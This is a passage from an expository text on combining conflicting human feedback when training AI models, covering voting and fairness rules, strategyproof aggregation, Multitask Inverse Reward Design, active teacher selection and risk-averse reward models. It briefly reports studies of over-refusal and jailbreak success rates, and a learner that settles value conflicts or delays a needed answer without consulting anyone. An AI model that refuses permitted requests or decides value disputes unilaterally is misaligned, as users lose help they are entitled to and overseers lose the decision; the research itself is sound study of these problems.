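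### Equal weights, maximin and minimax regret

If the weights can't come from accuracy, a developer might look for a fairness rule. Equal weighting picks the answer with the highest total score. Maximin picks the answer whose lowest score is highest, to protect whichever side does worst. Minimax regret picks the answer whose largest regret is smallest, where a side's regret is the gap between its score for that answer and the best score it could have had.

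Here are four possible answers to the dose question, with illustrative scores on a scale that we assume both teachers share.

| | Helpfulness | Caution | Total | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 10 | 1 | **11** | 1 | 4 |
| Daily limit from the packet | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 | **3** |
| Warning with no figures | 4 | 4 | 8 | **4** | 6 |
| Refusal | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

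Each rule gives a different answer. The units matter just as much, because doubling every caution score makes all three rules give the daily limit. Adding 5 to every caution score instead switches maximin's answer to the daily limit and leaves the other two unchanged.

Harsanyi's argument supports equal weighting, but someone still has to decide whether to weight teachers or values equally. With seven helpfulness teachers and three caution teachers, helpfulness gets 70% of the weight if teachers count equally and 50% if values do. Maximin and minimax regret avoid this choice, because adding a teacher with the same scores as an existing one changes nothing. However, they are vulnerable to extreme scores. Under maximin, for example, a single teacher who gives very low scores can decide the outcome, however much everyone else loses.

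A developer doesn't have to choose between the total and the minimum. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, use weighted power means,

( Σ wₖuₖᵖ )^(1/p).

The power mean is the ordinary average when p = 1, and it approaches the geometric average as p approaches 0 and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. The method breaks the harder cases into a series of ordinary weighted sums, which take less computation to solve. The developer must choose p as well as the weights.

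Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, tested a rule that maximises total welfare subject to a minimum for each person. From 2,387 people's choices between chatbot replies, they estimated how much each person cared about each of 15 features of the replies, then calculated how well each person would do under every rule. They set zero welfare at how well a person would do if the model picked between two replies at random.

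Some people's welfare fell below zero under the plain total, under standard pooled training, and under a rule designed to discourage lying. The floor ruled this out by design, but it lowered average welfare, and a higher floor lowered it further. Most of the drop came from a few people, because accommodating their preferences meant a large loss of welfare for everyone else. Whether they deserve the protection depends on what they want, which isn't a factor in the calculation. The results also concern estimated preferences, since the researchers didn't train a chatbot under each rule and ask people what they thought of it.

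Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor on how well each person fares works by adding weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Maximin sets the floor as high as it can go with everyone still meeting it. A developer who finds it easier to choose the worst acceptable outcome than to choose weights can therefore set the floor, which then determines the weights.

### An accountable decision

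A company can also give the choice to a body that must explain its decision, such as a panel that includes clinicians and members of the public. Shapira and colleagues have a method for preparing a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for each of a wide range of rules, so the panel can compare policies instead of debating abstract weights. For the dose question, the panel might see how many worried parents each policy turns away and how many people in danger it gives figures to.

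A panel doesn't know the right weight any better than anyone else, and its members may disagree as much as the teachers do. But someone chooses the weight with or without a panel, and a panel lets people know who chose, challenge the reasons and ask for a change. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between annotators who extend the developer's own judgment, annotators who supply evidence, and annotators who have authority to decide. It puts OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, in the first group. InstructGPT's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This screening could exclude an applicant with unusual views about caution before any pooling began. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave who should set the weights to governance.

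### Teachers who exaggerate

Any rule that depends on the teachers' reports gives them a reason to misreport. Suppose a developer asks how forthcoming the model should be, from 0 to 10, and uses the average. The helpfulness teacher wants 7 and the caution teacher wants 4. Honest reports give 5.5. If the helpfulness teacher claims to want 10, the average is exactly 7. The caution teacher can reply with 0, which lowers the average to 5. Neither can then do better by changing their report, so both stay at the extremes. The developer also can't tell what the teachers really want, because teachers who wanted 9 and 1 would send the same reports.

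Overstatement is a particular risk with teachers whose job is to champion one value. An ordinary annotator may have no stake in the result, but a teacher told to defend caution could see overstating as part of the job.

The median gives better protection. If five teachers want 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9, the median is 6. The teacher who wants 7 gains nothing by claiming 10, since the median stays at 6, and a claim below 6 would lower it. Economists call such a rule strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) notes that on a single scale the median also minimises the total distance from what people want, and that taking a separate median on each of several scales is also strategyproof.

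When teachers split into two camps, the median is whatever the larger camp wants. If seven teachers want 7 and three caution teachers want 4, the average is 6.1 but the median is 7, the same as if the caution teachers weren't there. Adding five more caution teachers would move the median to 4. With only two teachers, every point between 4 and 7 is a median, so the developer needs another way to pick one. It could add a fixed vote of its own. If that vote is 5.5, the median of the three is 5.5, and neither teacher can get a result it prefers by lying. But the fixed vote decides the result whenever it falls between the teachers' votes, so the developer has again chosen the weight itself.

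### Paying for honesty

Payments can replace a median as a way to encourage honest reports. *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which teachers report a probability for each answer instead of picking a winner. The payments make truthful reporting each teacher's best choice, and the pooled result maximises a measure of the group's welfare.

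Payment schemes for training language models often extend VCG, a classic design named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, in which each person pays for the loss their report causes others. Suppose each teacher's dissatisfaction, in dollars, is the square of the distance between the result and what they want. If the helpfulness teacher honestly reports 7 and the caution teacher honestly reports 4, the result is the average, 5.5. The helpfulness teacher's dissatisfaction is 1.5², or $2.25, and they pay another $2.25 for the caution teacher's loss, for a total cost of $4.50. Claiming 10 would bring the result to 7 and remove the helpfulness teacher's dissatisfaction, but they would pay 3², or $9. Their total cost for any result x is (x − 7)² + (x − 4)², which is lowest at 5.5, and they can get that result only by reporting 7.

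The scheme requires teachers to express their concerns in dollars, which brings back the problem of units. Wealthier teachers could pay for influence more easily, and a teacher who thinks an answer may lead to someone's death has no obvious way to put a price on that concern. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider payments often impractical. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), teachers can instead be rewarded for honesty with more influence in later rounds. That makes sense if later evidence shows who was honest, but no such evidence would show whether a report about values was sincere.

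### Honest reports without payments

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that standard methods are easy to manipulate. In one of their examples, we can read the two features of an answer as usefulness and safety. The helpfulness teacher cares only about usefulness, and the caution teacher only about safety. One answer scores 0.5 on both, and another scores 0.75 on usefulness and 0 on safety. If both teachers report honestly, the first answer wins by 1 to 0.75. If the helpfulness teacher pretends to dislike safety as much as the caution teacher likes it, safety cancels out of the total and the second answer wins by 0.75 to 0.5, which leaves the caution teacher with nothing. In the worst case, a single strategic teacher can remove almost all the benefit the group could have had.

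They also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k teachers can end up with only 1/k of the best possible welfare, however much data it has. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which such a method must either always follow one particular teacher or always choose between the same two answers.

Their own method leaves teachers a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each teacher cares about each feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under pessimistic assumptions about what remains uncertain. The most a teacher can gain by lying shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each teacher makes, provided those comparisons cover the possible policies well. If there are also many teachers, the policy approaches the best one.

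These guarantees are a poor fit for a conflict between helpfulness and caution because they require that a policy can set each feature independently, so that the model could be as useful and as safe as possible at once. They also rely on the median teacher being close to the average one. If seven teachers slightly want more of a feature and three strongly want less, the median preference is for more of it even when the average preference is for less. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), which aims to give each group influence in proportion to its size, also gives up strict strategyproofness and instead limits how much a group can gain by misreporting.

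Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid part of the problem by ignoring how strongly teachers feel. Every teacher votes on each choice between two answers, and gaining a vote never lowers an answer's chance of being given. In their model, rules of this kind are strategyproof, meaning that no teacher can gain by misreporting. One such rule picks a teacher at random for each question and gives the answer that teacher prefers, and a single trained model can reproduce its average effects. Standard pooled training approaches a strategyproof rule as teachers' choices become fully consistent. When choices are less consistent, a teacher who prefers an answer only 71% of the time can gain by choosing it every time. The strategyproofness result covers a model that faces the same pairs of answers as the teachers did, so it doesn't remove the incentive to misreport when a Borda count ranks three or more answers.

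On the painkiller question, picking a teacher at random gives the full answer half the time and a refusal the other half, but never the careful answer that both teachers could accept. The logarithmic pool favours that answer, but it lets teachers gain by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from random choice has no limit when a few people feel strongly and most others feel slightly the opposite way, although it was moderate in all four of their datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. A few caution teachers who fear a death, outnumbered by helpfulness teachers who mildly prefer a fuller answer, would be much closer to that worst case than the datasets were.

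## Staying uncertain when the teachers conflict

Every method so far turns the teachers' judgments into one fixed signal before anyone uses the learner. A developer could instead let the learner keep several candidate rewards, act when they all rank the same action highest, and ask a person when they don't. For the painkiller question, both teachers accept an answer that explains how to reach a poison centre, so the learner could give that information at once and withhold the toxic doses until it knew more.

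*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies this approach for two sources of information about one person's wishes. In the paper's example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. A method that learns from her statements would be confident that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her choices would be confident that she prefers cake, so at least one of them would be confident and wrong. Alice may have said she wanted toast only to impress her friends, or she may really want to eat better but keep giving in.

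### Why Bayes' rule fails

The textbook way to combine two sources is Bayes' rule,

p(θ | source 1, source 2) ∝ p(θ) · p(source 1 | θ) · p(source 2 | θ),

where θ is the list of weights in the true reward. This is multiplicative pooling again, and it is correct if the sources err independently and the learner has the right model of how each one errs. If a model is wrong, statisticians call it misspecified.

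Suppose the first method gives a probability of about 99% that Alice wants toast, 1% that she wants pasta and 0.001% that she wants cake, and the second gives the same figures with toast and cake swapped. If all three start out equally likely, multiplying the probabilities and rescaling gives toast and cake about 8% each and pasta 83%, although both methods gave pasta only 1%. This result depends on the difference between 1% and 0.001%, and a misspecified model is likely to get such small probabilities wrong.

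Bayes' rule can also leave the learner just as confident when the sources disagree as when they agree. Suppose two sources estimate the same weight in the reward, and the learner assumes that each estimate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. With no other information, the combined estimate is the average of the two, with a standard deviation of 0.71, whether the sources report 5 and 5 or 0 and 10. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a distribution that widens when the sources conflict.

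### Keeping options open

An agent can't learn everything about a person's wishes before it acts. As Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, a household robot shouldn't have to learn how the walls should be painted before it bakes a cake. The agent has to do its task while preserving option value, which is the ability to pursue whichever reward turns out to be right.

To protect it, they adapt an earlier method called attainable utility preservation. Let Q_r(action) be the most reward the agent can expect, according to candidate reward r, if it takes that action now. The impact of an action is

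average over r of max( Q_r(do nothing) − Q_r(action), 0 ),

and the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward minus λ times its impact. The penalty applies to single actions instead of whole plans, so the agent can start a plan and pause just before the step that would close something off.

Suppose a robot can turn flour into dough, and dough into either cake or toast. Alice is equally likely to want either, and the right one is worth 1. Making dough rules out neither, so its impact is zero. Baking the cake has an expected reward of 0.5, but it also has a 50% chance of ruling out toast worth 1, so its impact is 0.5 too. With λ = 1, baking scores 0. Waiting scores about 0.5, because the robot can still make either food later. The robot therefore makes the dough and stops, which is the right time to ask Alice which food she wants.

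A chatbot asked for the toxic dose is in a similar position, because it can't take the figure back after giving it, but it can refuse and then give the figure a minute later. If a child has swallowed the tablets, though, a minute's delay may also do irreversible harm. The formula would miss that harm because it measures impact relative to doing nothing, so doing nothing always has an impact of zero.

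### Four requirements

Krasheninnikov and colleagues set out four properties (they call them desiderata) that a distribution over rewards should have.

First, it should include rewards that take some weights from one source and some from the other. The sources may have got different things wrong, in which case the true reward combines parts of each.

The set of possible rewards should also include trade-offs between the sources. Suppose an assistant has to book Alice one of four flights, which cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours respectively. Alice said she wanted the shortest, but she has usually chosen cheap ones. The assistant should consider rewards that favour each of the four flights, including the two that compromise between price and time, and check with her before booking.

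Third, where both sources lead to the same behaviour, the distribution should too. If both would have the robot use soap on the dishes, it shouldn't need to ask whether to use soap. The strong version of this requirement says that every reward in the distribution must preserve agreement on any one aspect of behaviour, even if the sources disagree about everything else.

The last requirement is that the behaviours the sources recommend be about equally probable. Otherwise, the agent will protect one option and neglect the other.

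The third requirement is in tension with the first because the more a learner relies on what the sources agree about, the less protection it has if they share a mistake.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Their main method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviour instead of rewards. It draws one reward from the distribution in three steps.

1. Pick a random number b between 0 and 1.
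2. Simulate a batch of behaviour. Each run comes from an agent that pursues the first source's reward with probability b, and otherwise from an agent that pursues the second's.
3. Find a single reward that would explain the whole batch if one agent had produced it.

Repeating these steps with new values of b gives the distribution. The third step, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from behaviour. This version assumes a noisily rational agent, which usually picks the better action but makes more mistakes when the stakes are small. It finds a reward that leads such an agent to produce, on average, the same features as the batch, such as the same number of cakes and slices of toast.

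This matching gives MIRD its guarantee. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the behaviour recommended by the two sources is truly worth V₁ and V₂. An agent that follows any reward in the distribution then achieves

αV₁ + (1 − α)V₂

for some α between 0 and 1, which can't be less than the smaller of V₁ and V₂. So no reward in the distribution does worse than the worse of the two inputs.

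Adding the two rewards does not protect a feature that both sources' choices share. Suppose one source's reward depends only on how tasty a dish is, the other's depends only on how cheap it is, and each source's favourite dish happens to contain no nuts. The dish with the highest total may be a third one that does contain nuts, which would be worse for Alice than either favourite if she is allergic. Krasheninnikov and colleagues construct an abstract case of this kind.

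The guarantee also rules out good compromises. If we treat each type of answer to the painkiller question as a feature, every reward that MIRD draws reproduces a linear pool of the teachers' rows with a random weight, apart from sampling noise, so B stays at 28%. The guarantee doesn't help if both sources are badly wrong. It covers an agent that follows one reward from the distribution, but an agent that maximises the average of many could still end up with the nuts.

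A variant called MIRD-IF (for "independent features") simulates an agent for every patchwork of the two rewards, as well as for each original. It meets the first two requirements, which MIRD does not always do, but only a weak version of the third.

### The cooking tests

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared seven methods in a simulated kitchen laid out on a grid. The agent can make flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or toast, and it can't undo any of these steps. Each agent used the option-value rule.

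In the main test, one source valued cake at 3 and toast at 0, the other valued toast at 3 and cake at 0, and both valued pasta at 1. The first requirement implies that the agent should keep the flour so that it can still make pasta, because both sources might be wrong about their favourites, in which case cake and toast are worth 0 and pasta is best. The strong version of the third requirement implies that the agent should make dough, because both sources would have it make cake or toast and never pasta.

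No method could both keep the flour and make dough. MIRD made dough and stopped, as did a method that takes random weighted averages of the two rewards. MIRD-IF and three other methods kept the flour. An agent that added the rewards together went on to make cake or toast, because a single reward left it with no uncertainty and so no reason to stop. The test can't show whether keeping the flour or making dough is better. That depends on how the developer thinks the sources go wrong, a judgment the method can't provide.

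In another test, both sources favoured cake, one with a weight of 1 and the other with about 0.1. The agent baked the cake under every method except the one that used Bayes' rule with normally distributed noise. That method estimated cake's value at 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which left a 22% chance that cake was bad, so the agent didn't bake it.

In the last test, toast was worth 1 under one source's reward and cake was worth between 0.01 and 0.7 under the other's, which raises the problem of units again. With cake at 0.1, a weighted average of the rewards favours cake only if its source gets more than 91% of the weight. MIRD and MIRD-IF compare behaviour instead, so the size of the numbers matters less, and they were the least likely to favour toast by default. They sometimes did nothing, because the third step can give dough a negative value.

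These results come from five runs of each test in a very small world. MIRD requires an exact model of what each action does, a list of every possible situation, and a full round of inverse reinforcement learning for each reward it draws. None of that is practical for a language model. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested only the pausing and left for later work how well the distributions help an agent choose what to ask.

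### Choosing whom to ask

If the learner can ask several teachers, the obvious choice is the one who makes the fewest mistakes. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that this is often wrong. They add one number to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that a teacher prefers answer i to answer j with probability

σ( κ (U(i) − U(j)) ),

where U is the true value of an answer and κ is the teacher's rationality. (Papers usually write β for κ, but here β is already the price of moving away from the reference policy.) A teacher with κ = 0 guesses, and one with a very large κ always picks the better answer.

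Suppose i is already established as the better option and the learner must estimate by how much. A teacher with κ = 50 picks i practically every time whether the gap is 1 or 3, so its answers don't help. A teacher with κ = 1 picks i 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3, so the learner can estimate the gap from how often this teacher picks the worse option.

Barnett and colleagues tested the idea with simulated restaurant recommendations and 21 teachers whose rationality ranged from 0 to 4. For each of 100 questions, the learner chose the teacher whose reply would most reduce its expected error. It learned more accurately than learners that always asked the most rational teacher or picked one at random. It began with highly rational teachers to learn which features were good or bad, then moved to noisier ones to learn how much each feature mattered.

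*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds the decision of when to ask a teacher. In its Hidden Utility Bandit, the learner has a set of options, each of which produces various items with fixed but unknown probabilities. At each step, the learner can either choose an option and receive an item without being told its worth, or pay a teacher to compare two items. The paper's algorithm, active teacher selection, keeps a probability distribution over everything the learner doesn't know and searches ahead for the step with the best long-run result.

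The experiment involved recommending conferences to a student, with three professors as the teachers. Over 1,000 steps, active teacher selection earned more reward than methods that gathered opinions for a fixed period and then stopped learning. That result is less impressive than it looks, because the fixed-period methods always asked the middle professor, whose rationality was 0.01. With the study's example scores, that professor would prefer the most relevant type of paper to the least relevant only 52% of the time. A version of the algorithm that chose when to ask but got a random professor typically failed to find the best conference.

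Freedman and colleagues also say that this professor can sometimes be more informative than one with a rationality of 50. That is true in principle, but the learner would need about 40,000 comparisons from this professor to tell a gap of 1 from a gap of 3. To be useful for this purpose, a teacher has to be wrong occasionally, and the learner has to know roughly how often.

### When the teachers share no utility

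The bandit and restaurant learners both assume that all the teachers have the same utility function U and differ only in how reliably they report it. Freedman and colleagues put disagreement over values outside their scope, and Barnett and colleagues leave it to future work. MIRD also assumes one true reward. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that if the two rewards it combines belonged to two people, adding them would correspond to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

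When teachers don't share a U, the method for estimating rationality treats a difference in values as carelessness, as the Dawid–Skene model did. If a teacher picks the worse of two answers with probability P, then κ times the gap between the answers is log(1/P − 1). Suppose the learner believes the full answer about painkillers (A) is better than the careful one (B). The helpfulness teacher picks B 29% of the time, which gives +0.92. The caution teacher picks it 93% of the time, which gives −2.64 and would require a negative κ. The model doesn't allow negative rationality, so its closest fit is that the caution teacher guesses at random, which leaves the learner no reason to ask that teacher anything.

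Treating both teachers as equally rational is no better. If the learner queries them equally often about every pair of answers, its estimated scores converge to those that fit the teachers' averaged choices, with B 0.45 above both A and C. Its uncertainty about these scores is still large after a few dozen replies but almost gone after a million, even though neither teacher has scores like these.

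Asking Alice works because she can say what she wants. When the helpfulness and caution teachers disagree over values, asking either one again only produces the same view. The learner would have to refer the disagreement to someone with the authority to decide. When the teachers' judgments depend on facts, such as whether a child has swallowed anything, the learner can still ask the user.

### Uncertain rewards in language models

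In language models, researchers have mostly used uncertainty about rewards to make the learner more pessimistic. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the general approach of lowering an answer's effective reward when the reward model's estimate is uncertain. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied this approach to mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in 2023. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, which is wide where the unlabelled groups disagree. A risk-averse learner then gives lower rewards to answers with a wide range.

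The best risk-averse version ranked the harmful reply higher for 13.4% of jailbreaks, down from 25.1% for the standard model, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Risk aversion caused the improvement, since the same model without it ranked the harmful reply higher 32.1% of the time. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) uses a set of reward functions for the same purpose and can score an answer by the 10th percentile of its rewards across the set.

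On the painkiller question, the two teachers' scores differ by 3.56 for both A and C but are equal for B, so a risk-averse learner would choose B if the two scales are comparable. This is close to judging each option by the lower of its two scores, and it settles the conflict without consulting anyone.

In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) have the learner choose which labels to request. For each pair of answers, it can request a label for helpfulness, a label for harmlessness, or both. It prefers labels that it expects to contradict the current policy and to teach it something new. Pairs on which the two objectives disagree tend to qualify. If the learner expects the helpfulness label to favour the first answer with probability 0.9 and the harmlessness label to favour it with probability 0.1, the policy's own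 probability must differ from at least one of these by 0.4 or more.

They trained three models, buying 1,800 labels for each, and compared this method with buying labels at random. The table gives the results for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Model | Average score, random | Average score, chosen | Weaker value, random | Weaker value, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 | 10.72 | 5.43 | 6.74 |
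| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.27 | 8.71 | 3.79 | 7.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.42 | 9.66 | 8.54 | 9.13 |

In 50% to 60% of the pairs the learner chose, the two values favoured different answers. When Vu and colleagues made the learner skip these pairs, the average score fell for all three models. It also fell on two other datasets, with four and five values. This is good evidence against discarding disputed comparisons. But reward models both supplied the labels and scored the results, so the study doesn't show how human teachers would respond. The learner's uncertainty also affects only which labels it requests. Training then combines the two values with equal weights, using RACO's clipped gradient method.

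*AERO* (2026) also requests feedback selectively, only where several reward models strongly disagree. This is a sensible way to find gaps in the data, but it could miss a conflict between teachers. Reward models trained on the same mixed comparisons may all learn that the teachers split evenly over A and C, in which case the models would agree with each other and *AERO* would not request feedback on that conflict.

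### Asking the user

A deployed model can also defer by asking the user a question before it answers. People often hesitate over hard moral choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that people expressed indecision more broadly than language models in dilemmas about who should receive a transplant. A comparison that forces the teacher to pick one of two answers gives the learner no example of this hesitation.

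Models also tend not to ask about ordinary ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognise an ambiguous question when told to analyse it, but rarely ask for clarification when told to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask.

Instructions can change this. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation. When the prompt told the model to resolve ambiguity first, the share of clarifying responses rose from 32.3% to 47.4%.

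The clarifying prompts didn't make the models better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured this with d′, which compares how often a model refuses unsafe requests with how often it refuses safe ones. It was 2.28 with the clarifying prompts and 2.46 with prompts to answer directly. For a model that wrongly refuses 5% of safe requests, these scores correspond to refusing about 74% and 79% of unsafe ones. But the measure counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, even when the request is dangerous and asking is a reasonable first step. An AI judge labeled the responses, and a human rater agreed with only 72 of 105 final labels. The study also scored only the models' first responses, so it doesn't show whether a user's reply would have helped them decide.
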